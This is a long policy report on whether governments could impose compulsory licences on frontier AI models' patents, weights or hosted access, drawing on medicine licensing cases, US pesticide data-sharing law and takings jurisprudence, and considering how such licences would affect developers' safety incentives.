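# Compulsory licensing of frontier AI models and its effect on safety incentives

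## What compulsory licensing is and how it could apply to frontier AI

A compulsory licence is permission from a government or court to use a protected technology without the owner's consent, in return for payment. The owner keeps the patent and can go on selling, but can no longer refuse to share the technology. The best-known cases concern medicines, which governments have licensed this way when a patented drug cost too much or ran short. Navarro and Vieira (2021), in *Compulsory Licensing*, a review of the research on medicines, cite a count of 156 countries and territories whose laws or regional agreements provide for such licences. Actual use is much rarer. A database they describe records 100 instances from 2001 to 2016 in which governments moved to license a medicine or to use the patent themselves. They went through with 81 of them.

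Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To widen access to such a model, or to a method that makes models safer, a government could in principle order the developer (the company that trained the model) to license it. The developer would then probably earn less from its work and might lose some control over how others use it. Either change could affect how much the developer spends on safety. No government appears to have ordered such a licence, so most of the evidence comes from medicines, other industries and economists' formal models. The past behaviour of AI companies provides evidence on only a few points.

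### Other things called licensing

In AI policy, "licensing" can also mean requiring an operating permit, which is official approval to build or release a model. OpenAI meant permits when it called for the licensing of frontier models in 2023, a call described in *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) bases its templates for such permits on US aircraft type certification, staged drug approval and nuclear safety regulation.

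The United States moved somewhat in this direction in 2026. An executive order of 2 June directed security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a scheme that lets developers ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. Reddy (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* because the government used the scheme within weeks to shape the release of two models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing".

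A permit can stop or delay a release, but it leaves the developer as the only owner of the model. A compulsory licence instead adds users whom the developer did not choose. A government could combine the two, for instance by giving compulsory licences only to companies that hold a permit.

The phrase "compulsory licence" has another meaning in AI policy, which comes from copyright. AI companies train their models on books, articles and films, and some have bought exclusive access to publishers' archives. Kristelia García proposes to let such exclusive deals run for a limited time, perhaps six months, after which any AI company could train on the material at a rate set in law. She would make that rate slightly worse than a fair bargain, so that both sides would rather negotiate. Her proposal would require publishers to license their material to AI companies, whereas compulsory licensing of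 frontier models would require AI companies to license their models to others.

### How a licence on a medicine works

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (2017), or TRIPS, sets the international rules and binds the organization's members. Article 31 regulates the procedure for a compulsory licence on a patent and leaves each country free to choose the grounds. For example, India granted its first compulsory licence on a medicine under these rules to Natco, an Indian maker of generic drugs. The licence covered sorafenib, a drug for advanced kidney and liver cancer that Bayer sold as Nexavar. Bayer challenged the licence before several bodies, and the Bombay High Court's judgment in *Bayer Corporation vs. Union of India* (2014) sets out the facts.

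An applicant for a compulsory licence must first ask the owner for a licence on reasonable commercial terms and fail to get one within a reasonable time, which under Indian law is ordinarily six months at most. Natco wrote to Bayer on 6 December 2010, proposing to sell the drug for less than 10,000 rupees per month of treatment, against Bayer's price of 280,428. Bayer refused three weeks later. Its lawyers later argued that the letter had been closer to a threat than a request, but the judges held that Natco had made the effort to get a licence and that Bayer had clearly refused.

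A government may waive the request in a national emergency or another extremely urgent situation, for public non-commercial use, or to remedy conduct that a court or agency has found anti-competitive. In an emergency or other urgent situation, it must still notify the owner as soon as reasonably practicable. Natco relied on none of these exceptions.

The authority must then judge the application on its individual merits. In India, anyone with an interest may apply three years after the patent is granted. The applicant has to show that the public's reasonable requirements remain unmet, that the price is not reasonably affordable, or that nobody works the invention in India. Natco applied in July 2011 on all three grounds, and the Controller of Patents granted the licence on 9 March 2012. Bayer's own evidence did much to weaken its case. Its medical director for India estimated that 8,842 patients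 needed the drug, but Bayer had supplied about 200 of them in 2011.

Price was harder to assess. Jha, Antani and Gokhale (2012) point out in *First Compulsory License Order*, a law firm's analysis, that the Controller never worked out what a reasonably affordable price would have been. The High Court later said that a patent office has neither the powers nor the staff to work this out, and has to decide from the prices the two sides put forward. An authority judging whether access to a frontier model was affordable could easily face the same problem.

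Article 31 also limits what the licensee gets. The scope and duration of the licence must fit its purpose. The owner stays free to sell and to license others, and the licensee can transfer the licence only together with the business that uses it. Natco's licence let it make the drug only in its own factory and only for the two cancers. Estavillo (2012), in *India Grants First Compulsory Licence, For Bayer Cancer Drug*, adds that Natco had to give the drug free to at least 600 needy patients a year and keep to a price ceiling of less than $180 for a month's tablets.

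The licence must serve mainly the domestic market. A later addition, Article 31bis, lifts that limit for medicines exported to eligible importing countries, but not for other products. Natco's licence covered India alone, and a dispute over exports led to a second lawsuit. According to the Delhi High Court's *Bayer Corporation vs Union Of India & Ors* (2019), a judge ordered customs officers to stop exports of the licensed drug, and Natco then asked to send one kilogram of the active ingredient to China for clinical trials. The court first rejected Bayer's objection because Indian law exempts sales made to gather data for drug regulators. Customs officers can find a kilogram of a chemical, but they have no comparable way to stop a computer file.

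The owner must receive adequate remuneration that takes account of the licence's economic value; Natco paid 6 per cent of its net sales, and later 7 per cent. Both the grant and the payment must be open to independent review. Bayer appealed, and the Intellectual Property Appellate Board (2013) upheld the licence, having already refused to suspend it during the appeal. In July 2014 the High Court also rejected Bayer's arguments on supply and price. The authority can end a licence, with due protection for the licensee, once the circumstances that led to it have gone and are unlikely to return.

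By April 2011, Estavillo reports, Natco had developed its own process for making sorafenib and had official approval to produce and market it. It needed the compulsory licence to lift the legal ban, but it did not need Bayer's help. Patent law is meant to make such independent production possible, since TRIPS requires patent applicants to disclose an invention clearly enough for a skilled person to carry it out.

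### What there is to license in a frontier model

Permission alone may be of very little use with a frontier model. Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to what a user types. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model. No patent document contains the weights, and someone without them would have to train a model from scratch, at great expense. Many developers keep their weights as a trade secret, valuable information that the law protects only while the owner keeps it secret.

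Developers let others use their models in two main ways, which a draft statute by Dean W. Ball lists as separate "distribution modes". Under hosted access, users send requests over the internet to computers run by the developer or a custodian, and the weights stay on those computers. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Chinese companies now dominate open-weight releases, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026). Publication is hard to undo, and *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the premise that developers lose control once the weights are out.

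Whether a licensee receives a model's weights or hosted access matters for safety because it affects which safeguards stay in place. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and account checks that limit harmful use. Safety training changes the weights, so a licensee who holds them can weaken its effects by training the model further. Filters, monitoring and account checks run on the computers that host the model, so a licensee with only the weights would have to rebuild them or do without. A licensee with hosted access would normally get the model with its safeguards intact.

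A government could also license a safety technique (a method, tool or dataset that makes a model less likely to do or enable harm) rather than a model. This would be closer to the sorafenib case, at least where the developer has patented or published the technique.

As of early December 2026, no law or bill in the United States appears to provide specifically for compulsory licences on frontier models. It is less clear whether the European Union, India or other countries have such a law or bill. Compulsory licensing under general patent law may already cover some AI techniques, because TRIPS makes patents available in all fields of technology and Article 31 is not confined to medicines. For semiconductor technology, Article 31 allows compulsory licences only for public non-commercial use or to remedy anti-competitive conduct. Article 31 deals with patents and does not cover secret model weights.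 A separate article of TRIPS protects undisclosed information.

Some American bills propose measures similar to compulsory licensing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal that covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have to give a federal evaluation programme their code, training data and weights on request. This access would be for testing and would not entitle a rival to use the model.

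By contrast, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill from July, counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident". It would also require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports. A compulsory licence would make the access authorised, but more parties would still hold the weights. A government that adopted both policies would have to explain why a licensee's copy was less worrying than a stolen one.

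### Why developers spend on safety

A safety incentive is any gain or avoided loss that makes a developer spend on safety or delay a risky release. There are at least six, and this report considers how a compulsory licence would change each. Statutes and bills address two of them, liability and regulation. The analysis of the other four relies on reasoning about how companies behave, which data from other industries can only partly test.

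Customers may pay more for a safer model. A hospital or a bank, for example, has good reason to prefer one that does not leak records or exceed its instructions. A licensee that sells the same model for less would take some of that extra income and so reduce the developer's return on its safety work. But if the licensee's version had weaker safeguards, the developer's own service might stand out more.

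A developer that causes a scandal loses the trust of the same customers, and of investors, officials and the press. Once several companies run one model, outsiders may not know whose version failed. The developer could be blamed for a licensee's carelessness or escape blame for its own, so careful work does less for its reputation.

Liability is the prospect of paying for harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that US Senate negotiators want AI companies to owe a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid causing harm. A licence raises the question of who owes that duty when a licensee runs or modifies the model. Ball's draft would treat anyone who substantially modifies a model's weights as the developer of the modified version. A rule like that protects the original developer from paying for harm caused by other people's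 changes, but it may also weaken the developer's incentive to build safeguards that survive those changes.

A compulsory licence would probably affect regulation less than any other safety incentive. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer would have the same duties under such laws even if its royalties were low. The licensee might not have those duties, because it could be too small for the laws to apply or could operate in another country.

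A company that is six months ahead of its nearest rival can use two of those months for further tests and still release first. If a licence gives the rival the same model, the company may lose that extra time. But the rival might also feel less need to rush out a model of its own, so licensing could either intensify or ease the race overall.

Staff conviction is the hardest to observe. Some researchers and managers would work on safety whether or not it paid. A compulsory licence does not change their beliefs, but it could reduce their funding. It could also weaken their case for holding back a dangerous model, if colleagues can reply that the government may order the company to share it anyway.

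## What the licensee would have to be given

Natco needed only permission to make sorafenib, because a patent publishes the invention. The same is true of other small-molecule drugs, which chemists can analyse and copy. *Compulsory licensing of trade secrets* (Gurgula and Hull, 2021) points out that a licensee does not even need the owner's manufacturing process, because any process that yields the same molecule will do.

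A frontier model's weights are unpublished, and even a licensee that could afford to repeat the training run would end up with different weights. A licensee that wants the model itself needs a copy of the original weights or access to a computer that holds them. The government must therefore order the developer to provide one or the other, whereas a compulsory patent license only stops the owner from objecting when others use the invention.

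This limits which governments could use such a licence. India could not obtain weights stored in California the way it licensed sorafenib. Gurgula and Hull warn that a country ordering a foreign company to transfer its secrets would need courts in the company's home country to enforce the order, and that many countries have no treaty for this. Most governments would have to bargain instead, perhaps by making the transfer a condition of selling the model in their market, and the developer could then stay out of that market.

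A licence could cover patents, weights, hosted access or know-how. The law protects each differently, and some transfers would be much harder for a government to reverse than others.

### Patents

A patent lasts about 20 years, and a licensee could use the patented method to train or run its own models. But there may be little worth licensing. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that American patent law requires a specific, definable invention and excludes abstract ideas, which can include a new algorithm or model architecture. Musser attributes most progress in AI to better data, more computing power, management and accumulated skill, which patents rarely cover.

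A compulsory licence can typically cover only granted patents, and patent offices often take years to grant one. An AI technique could be out of date by then.

Patent licences are the easiest to end. The licensee must stop using the invention, and the owner still has a patent that it can license to someone else. The licensee keeps what it has learned, but most of that was already public in the patent. A model trained by the patented method would still exist after the licence ended, and the authority would have to decide whether the licensee could keep running it.

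### Weights

Article 39 of TRIPS is the international basis for the trade secret protection that developers rely on for their weights. Information qualifies if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can act against theft, bribery or breach of confidence.

If copyright or a database right covered weights, it would survive a leak, unlike trade secret protection. A developer with copyright could still sue people who copied weights that were already widely available online. US copyright looks unlikely to cover weights, because it requires a human author and, as Musser notes, weights come out of a mathematical process.

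It is similarly doubtful that copyright covers weights under European law. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a post on a legal blog, discusses three objections. One is that weights are numbers rather than program text, though copyright does cover compiled software, which is also numerical. Another is that no programmer controls their values. The hardest to overcome, according to the post, is that each weight has a technical function that only that number can express, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that such material is not original. Copyright does cover the small program that runs the model, but a licensee could run the weights with a different program.

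The EU gives a separate 15-year right to anyone who invests substantially in collecting, checking or presenting the contents of a database. The Court of Justice has held that money spent creating the contents does not count, and training looks a lot like creation. The post suggests that weights represent information already in the training data, so training could count as collecting and organising it. This seems strained, since two runs on the same data can produce different weights. Even if a court accepted the argument, the right belongs only to people and companies based in the EU, which would exclude most frontier developers.

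A licensee with the weights could run and retrain the model without telling the developer. *Unlocking the Weights*, a 2026 guide to using open-weight models by the law firm Cooley, lists monitoring, other safeguards and security fixes among the responsibilities that pass from the host to the user. Open-weight licences often restrict commercial use or forbid using the model to train a competitor. A compulsory licence could include similar terms, but the developer would have no technical means of enforcing them.

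A government also could not reliably undo the transfer. It could order the licensee to delete the file, but it could not be sure of finding every copy. Gurgula and Hull write that when a licensee breaks the terms, a patent owner can end the licence and find another licensee, but the owner of a leaked secret may have nothing left to license. They suggest that the government should guarantee the licensee's confidentiality, but they concede that a state might escape the obligation by claiming sovereign immunity. Their argument concerns manufacturing secrets, and it applies even more strongly to weights, because a stolen vaccine recipe is useless without a factory, while stolen weights are the finished product and need only computers to run.

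### Hosted access

A licence for hosted access would override the developer's freedom to choose its customers, but it would not have to override any right in the weights, because they would stay secret from users. A patent owner can comply with a licence by doing nothing, whereas hosted access would require continuing work from the developer or from a custodian holding a copy of the model. A reluctant developer could comply by offering a slow service or an old version of the model, so an order would have to specify capacity, speed and updates.

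The licensee could build and sell products that use the model, but it could change the model only as far as the host allowed. Companies have long licensed physical technology in a similar way. Gurgula and Hull describe a "turn-key" agreement, in which the owner builds the licensee's production line and can put the secret parts in sealed components that the licensee's staff cannot open.

A host can easily end access by closing the account, but some of the model's abilities may already have been copied by then. Musser describes how a company can record one model's answers to many requests and use them to train a smaller model that imitates it, for far less money. Developers already run this risk with paying customers. Compulsory access would increase it mainly where it forced a developer to serve a company it would otherwise have refused or cut off.

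### Know-how and the vaccine parallel

Know-how includes training recipes, evaluation tools and the systems that run a model's safeguards. Trade secret law can protect all of it, and copyright also protects human-written code. Secrecy may be the only protection for code written by an AI system, since the US Copyright Office takes the position that AI outputs have no copyright. Levine and Sarnoff's *Compelling Trade Secret Sharing* distinguishes a company's recorded knowledge from the expertise of its staff, which a government would find much harder to extract.

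The closest medical parallel is the COVID-19 vaccines that Moderna, and Pfizer with BioNTech, make from messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions to cells. Gurgula and Hull describe how the manufacturer grows the required DNA in bacteria, uses enzymes to copy it into messenger RNA, and combines the RNA with separately made fatty molecules called lipids to form tiny, uniform particles. Combining them is the most difficult step. It takes custom-built equipment that very precisely controls mixing, flow, concentration and temperature, and the companies worked out the process through extensive trial and error. A compulsory licence on their patents would not have obliged them to explain any of it beyond what the patents already disclosed.

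The companies were unwilling to share their know-how voluntarily. In May 2020 the World Health Organization set up a pool for sharing COVID-19 technology. It had received no contributions when Gurgula and Hull wrote in 2021. Johnson & Johnson refused to license its vaccine to Biolyse, a Canadian maker of cancer drugs with capacity for two million doses a month. These cases do not show how much faster production would have grown if a government had forced companies to share their know-how.

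Few governments had a clear power to compel the licensing of trade secrets. British law allows compulsory licences on patents but has no equivalent for trade secrets, according to Gurgula and McDonagh's *On Compulsory Licensing of Trade Secrets*. Gurgula and Hull argue that TRIPS leaves countries free to create one. The agreement expressly forbids compulsory licences on trade marks but has no such rule for trade secrets, and they infer that its drafters chose to leave those licences open to countries. A panel settling a trade dispute might not accept an inference drawn from an omission.

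Gurgula and Hull cite, as an example of what an order could contain, one that the US Federal Trade Commission imposed on the drug company Mallinckrodt. The company had to give a chosen licensee all its documents on making a hormone drug, let the licensee visit its manufacturing sites and make staff available to answer questions. The order also provided for an independent monitor. An equivalent for AI might cover code, training records, data filters and test results, with engineers available to explain them. But the Mallinckrodt order was a remedy for breaking competition law, and it applied to a company that American authorities could compel. Gurgula and Hull see no obvious way to make a foreign company send its scientists abroad for months, let alone make them teach well.

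The vaccine comparison holds for patents, which would be of limited use without know-how in either industry. It fits weights less well, because a licensee can run a model's weights without understanding how the developer trained them. The licensee would still need know-how to build the next model, and some to run the current one safely, for example to know which harmful requests get past the model's training and what its monitors tend to miss. A government that licensed only the weights would give the licensee the model's abilities at once but leave out much of the safety work, which users of open-weight models already have to do for themselves.

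Know-how also can't be fully taken back. A licensee can return documents, but its engineers will remember what they learned and may take it to their next employer. That matters less if the know-how is a safety technique that the government wants everyone to use.

### Sharing safety data under American pesticide law

The United States already has a form of compulsory licensing for safety information. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), companies must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it, and must support the application with health, safety and environmental tests. Monsanto, a chemical company, spent more than $23.6 million on the data it submitted. A later applicant can rely on a rival's tests instead of repeating them if it offers to pay.

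Congress took two attempts to make this kind of data sharing work. A 1972 law let the EPA use one company's data to assess another's product in return for "reasonable compensation", but exempted trade secrets without defining them. Companies sued, and several courts ruled that safety data could be trade secrets. The litigation largely stalled product registration. The EPA was also supposed to set the payment when companies disagreed, but one of its officials told Congress in 1977, "We frankly don't know how to do it."

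In 1978 Congress ended the exemption for health, safety and environmental data and had private arbitrators set the price. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the arbitration scheme in *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985), calling the 1978 changes a pragmatic way to spread the cost of safety information. The scheme came from talks between the major manufacturers and groups representing later applicants.

The U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides* sets out the present rules. For ten years after the EPA first registers a new active ingredient, nobody else may rely on the supporting data without the permission of the company that submitted them. That company can earn up to three more years by registering the pesticide for minor uses. After that, others may rely on the data if they offer compensation, until 15 years after the data were submitted, when use becomes free. If the two sides have not agreed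 on compensation after 90 days, either can start binding arbitration, and the EPA does not hold up the registration during the dispute. An original submitter that refuses to take part loses its right to payment, and a later applicant that refuses loses its registration.

The later applicant can rely on its rival's tests without having a copy, because the EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* allows it to cite everything relevant in the agency's files. Formulas and manufacturing processes keep their trade secret protection, as Lee (1984), then the government's chief advocate before the Supreme Court, assured the justices. The applicant therefore still has to make its own pesticide.

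One arbitration concerned butylate, a weedkiller first registered by Stauffer Chemical and later by PPG Industries. The arbitrators awarded Stauffer half of its direct testing costs, $1,465,000, plus 15 cents for every pound that PPG sold from 1983 to 1992. PPG argued that it owed only a share of the testing costs and that the per-pound payment was an improper charge for entering the market early. In *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument, finding that Congress had deliberately left the choice of formula to the arbitrators. Courts can also make a company pay such an award, according to ELR's case summary *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C* (2002).

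Forced sharing did not stop Monsanto from investing. The Supreme Court noted in 1984 that the company had kept expanding its research and submitting data since the 1978 changes. This is weak evidence because it covers one company over a few years. Monsanto also had little choice about testing, because it could not sell a pesticide in the United States without the data. If no law requires an AI developer to run a particular test, the developer could respond to forced sharing by dropping that test.

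A direct copy of FIFRA would suit only some AI safety work. Stauffer's tests were useful to PPG because both companies sold the same chemical. Tests on one AI model reveal much less about another, and even a retrained copy of the same model needs new tests. The scheme would work best when licensees run the original model unchanged, or when they are given evaluation tools that work on many models.

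Another part of FIFRA may be easier to adapt. When the EPA requires more data on a pesticide already on sale, the companies that sell it can produce the data jointly, with an arbitrator to divide the cost if necessary. The EPA can suspend the registration of a company that does not contribute. A government could similarly make every company that runs a licensed model contribute to new safety tests, so that the original developer would not have to pay for all of them.

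### *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*

Monsanto challenged the 1978 rules under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A district court agreed and blocked the rules. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), though it accepted part of Monsanto's case.

The justices held that a trade secret is property under the Fifth Amendment if state law recognises it as such. The owner of a secret can sell it or put it in a trust, and the right to exclude others is central to its value. The owner loses that property when the government discloses the secret or lets others use it, even if the information remains useful to the owner, because its value lay in the advantage it gave over competitors.

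Whether the government owed Monsanto anything depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data:

- Before 22 October 1972, no law promised that the agency would keep the data to itself. Pesticides had long been a matter of public concern, so Monsanto had to allow for the possibility of disclosure. Using or disclosing these data was not a taking.
- From then until 30 September 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and guaranteed that the EPA would neither publish them nor use them for a rival. Breaking that guarantee would be a taking, unless arbitration fully compensated Monsanto for the loss in value.
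- After that, Monsanto knew that others would eventually be able to use its data and submitted them anyway, in exchange for permission to sell. This was not a taking either.

Justice O'Connor disagreed about the earliest data and thought that publishing them would be a taking. Monsanto also objected that the scheme took its property for the private benefit of its competitors. The majority replied that avoiding duplicate research and letting more companies into the market served a public purpose. It also held that Monsanto could go through arbitration and then sue the government for any shortfall in compensation, but could not have the scheme stopped.

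### Would a licence on weights be a taking?

Weights would probably count as property under this ruling, since they fit the definition of a trade secret. Patents may not, which would give them less constitutional protection than weights. Musser cites a 2006 appeals court decision that patent owners have no constitutional claim when the government infringes their patents.

A court would probably require compensation if the government ordered a developer to give a competitor the weights of an existing model that it had kept to itself. The government could argue that nobody promised developers their weights would be safe from licensing, much as nobody had promised Monsanto secrecy before 1972. The comparison is not very convincing, because Monsanto had handed its data to an agency in order to sell its products. The developer has made no such exchange, so the order would look much more like a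 seizure.

The government would be in a stronger position with future models if it announced its terms before developers trained those models. It could, for example, grant operating permits only to developers that agreed to license their weights after a fixed number of years. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) similarly argues that a duty to disclose is easier to defend as a condition of entering a market than as a retroactive demand.

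Weights may still be too different from safety data for this to work, because weights are closer to a pesticide's formula, which FIFRA leaves secret. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a case that Musser discusses, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their formulas without compensation. Some scholars also believe that the government cannot make a company give up property rights in exchange for a permit.

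Current AI laws could make a later licence more expensive. Hattingh notes that the transparency laws in California and New York exempt trade secrets. An article in Lawfare warns that such exemptions could help companies argue that they had reasonably expected secrecy. The 1972 guarantee helped Monsanto make the same argument. Musser therefore advises lawmakers to state clearly which information the government may later disclose.

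Courts have begun to consider trade secrets in AI, though not weights. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the judge accepted that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own datasets too abstract. xAI had appealed by June. A developer defending its weights could identify the secret much more easily. It might also claim that a forced transfer violated its freedom of speech, although Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights.

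Compulsory hosted access is harder to classify. *Monsanto* treated letting a rival use a secret as equivalent to disclosing it. But users of a hosted model receive only its outputs, which developers already sell to the public, so a court might regard compulsory access as ordinary regulation of a service.

If a licence on weights did amount to a taking, the government could still impose it but would have to pay the developer for the loss in market value. By the reasoning in *Monsanto*, that loss includes the developer's advantage over its competitors. Full payment would leave the developer with about as much money for safety work as before, but it would not restore control over the model's safeguards or the months of extra testing that a lead can allow. However, Musser points out that the government can sometimes take property in an emergency without compensation, and that states have more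 freedom when they act to protect public health. A developer whose model the government licensed in a crisis might therefore receive little or nothing.

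## When a licence can be ordered and how companies respond to the threat

The common grounds for a compulsory licence are an emergency, the government's own use, the owner's failure to supply the market, and abuse of market power. Some national laws also allow one because of high prices or a lack of access to medicines, according to *Data exclusivity exceptions and compulsory licensing to promote generic medicines*.

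An emergency is the easiest ground to imagine for ordering a licence to an AI model. If attackers were breaking into hospital computers across a country, its government might want every hospital to have the model best at finding security flaws.

Government use does not require an emergency, and the user can be an agency or a private contractor. The United States has relied on it extensively (Dunn, ’t Hoen and colleagues, 2026, *TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines*). A standard clause in US procurement rules lets contractors use any US patent in their work for the government. An agency could therefore already have a contractor build on a patented AI technique, but not on secret weights.

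Failure to supply is a more awkward ground for a compulsory licence. In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Indian patent law allows a compulsory licence when the public's reasonable requirements remain unmet, and a restricted release like that of Mythos 5 would leave them unmet by design. A legislature that applied this ground to AI would need an exception for models that developers hold back for safety. Officials would then have to distinguish genuine safety reasons from commercial ones.

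### How often governments license medicines

Dunn and colleagues counted 149 cases from 2001 to 2024 in which a government used or announced a compulsory licence on a medicine, or somebody formally asked for one. Governments granted the licence in 91 cases and did not grant it in 49, and nine cases were still pending. The share granted fell from 70 per cent up to 2016 to 33 per cent after that, although a quarter of the later cases were still pending.

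Rich countries accounted for 15 per cent of the instances between 2005 and 2014 and 54 per cent in the following decade. The share rose partly because patients' groups campaigned for expensive drugs for cancer and rare diseases, and COVID-19 also renewed interest in compulsory licensing. But over the whole period rich countries granted only 42 per cent of the licences they considered, while developing countries granted 65 per cent.

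The figures for rich countries are probably more relevant to AI, since the developer's home government is best placed to order a licence for a frontier model. Judging by these figures, such a government might well raise the idea of a licence and then settle for something less.

Other governments could face retaliation if they tried to license an American frontier model. When Colombia moved to license the cancer drug imatinib in 2016, the United States and Switzerland pressured it heavily, and the United States threatened to withdraw from Colombia's peace process.

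### What the threat of a licence achieves

A company can often avoid a compulsory licence by offering something else. Of the 49 cases in which governments did not grant a licence, 23 ended in such an offer: 14 price cuts, eight voluntary licences and one donation.

Beall and Kuhn (2012) found a similar pattern in an earlier count, *Trends in Compulsory Licensing of Pharmaceuticals Since the Doha Declaration*. They identified 24 episodes between 1995 and mid-2011 in which public officials backed a licence. Twelve ended in a compulsory licence, seven in a discount alone and two in a voluntary licence alone. Four of the seven discounts went to Brazil. Another went to the United States, which reconsidered its policy on compulsory licences after the 2001 anthrax attacks and then bought the antibiotic ciprofloxacin from Bayer at a lower price.

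Neither count can show what the companies would have charged without the threat. Both also leave out any threats officials made in private, which may have worked better or worse than the public ones.

CSIS's *Tracking Global Compulsory Licensing Trends in Biopharmaceuticals* is much more sceptical that threats work. It describes Brazil's price cuts as short-term and notes that the country did not gain the ability to make the drugs itself. Its other main example is Tamiflu, a flu drug that several governments threatened to license in 2005. According to CSIS, none of them obtained extra supplies that way, and access improved only when the owner, Roche, licensed manufacturers in China and India. But Beall and Kuhn record that Taiwan and Argentina both received voluntary licences for flu drugs after considering compulsory ones. Roche may have been more willing to share because governments were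 threatening to license the drug without its consent.

A threat is most credible when the government can carry it out without the owner's help, as India could with sorafenib. A threat to license a model's weights is weaker, unless the developer has staff, computers or a large market within that government's reach.

Companies can also license voluntarily before anyone threatens them with a compulsory licence. The Medicines Patent Pool, founded in 2010, negotiates licences with patent owners so that generic manufacturers can supply poorer countries. It began with HIV drugs, has covered all patented essential medicines since 2018, and has negotiated more than 30 licences. In 2021 Merck used it to license molnupiravir, a COVID-19 pill, to 27 manufacturers.

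The pool may be one reason governments have issued very few compulsory licences for HIV drugs since 2016. But the patent owner still decides which countries a voluntary licence covers, and often leaves out middle-income countries. Dunn and colleagues think this helps explain why some of these countries resort to compulsory licences, as Colombia did for the HIV drug dolutegravir in 2023.

One country's licence occasionally changes what a company does everywhere. In March 2020, Israel licensed imports of generic lopinavir/ritonavir, an HIV drug that doctors were testing against COVID-19. AbbVie, which owned the drug, then said it would stop enforcing its patents on it worldwide. *Intellectual Property Rights and Access in Crisis* gives this decision as an example of how companies respond to the prospect of a licence.

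### What licences did for access to HIV drugs

Martin‐Bassols, Serra‐Burriel and Vokinger (2026), in *The Effects of Compulsory Licensing*, studied 39 licences on 21 HIV drugs in 11 countries, using quarterly sales and list prices from 2002 to 2022. They compared the changes in sales and prices after each licence with the changes over the same period in 61 countries that issued none. The difference is the estimated effect of the licence. This method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the licences, and they mostly did follow the same trend in the years before the licences.

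Sales rose by 0.21 standard deviations and prices fell by 0.19 (a standard deviation measures how widely a figure normally varies). Both estimates are uncertain, and the fall in prices could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.36. Sales grew slowly, taking eight years to reach about 0.4 standard deviations above the expected level, perhaps because health systems needed time to approve, buy and distribute the generic versions.

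Thailand issued 20 of the 39 licences and accounts for much of the result. In the other ten countries, the estimated rise in sales was 0.10, and the true effect could be zero. The data also leave out central government purchases and drugs supplied by donors, which may be a large share of HIV treatment in poorer countries. Voluntary licences were spreading during the same years, and the study cannot fully separate their effect from that of compulsory licences.

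Compulsory licences probably improved access to HIV drugs somewhat, at least in Thailand. It is hard to say how far this applies to AI, where the bottlenecks are different. A licensee with enough computing power could start using a model's weights within days, but the licence would not provide that computing power. If access grew as slowly as it did for HIV drugs, the licensed model would be obsolete long before most people benefited.

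### Existing powers that could compel access to AI

The essential-facility doctrine in competition law is the closest equivalent to a compulsory licence ordered because a company has abused its market power. It can require a dominant company to share something that its rivals need and cannot reasonably reproduce. American courts have asked whether a monopolist controls the facility, whether a rival could duplicate it, whether the monopolist refused access, and whether sharing is feasible. The US Supreme Court said in 2004, in a case about Verizon's telephone network, that it had never recognised the doctrine.

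European courts have been more willing to order sharing. In 2007 the EU's General Court upheld an order that made Microsoft give rival makers of server software the information their products needed to work with Windows, even though Microsoft said this would reveal trade secrets. The order did not cover Windows itself, so it is a better precedent for access to a model's interfaces than to its weights.

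A company seeking access to a frontier model would also have to show that it could not manage with another one, which is difficult while several developers sell competing models. Its case would be stronger if one developer moved far ahead of the others. But a successful claim could then take away the extra time for safety tests that the lead gave that developer.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025) creates a compulsory licence for crises that is valid across the whole bloc. It has applied since January 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can grant a licence only if all of these conditions hold:

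- The EU has declared an emergency under one of three existing laws. Two concern public health, and the third concerns disruption of the EU's internal market.
- The EU needs the protected invention to supply a product that is indispensable for dealing with the crisis.
- Other means, including a voluntary agreement, could not secure access within a reasonable time.
- The owner has had a chance to comment.

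The licence ends automatically when the emergency does. The owner can avoid a compulsory licence by agreeing to a voluntary one at any point in the procedure, so the regulation may work mainly as a threat.

The regulation covers more than medicines, so an internal-market emergency could in principle lead to a licence on a patented AI technique. The Commission need not wait for a patent to be granted, because the regulation also covers published applications. But it does not require anyone to disclose trade secrets, so it cannot be used to obtain unpublished weights.

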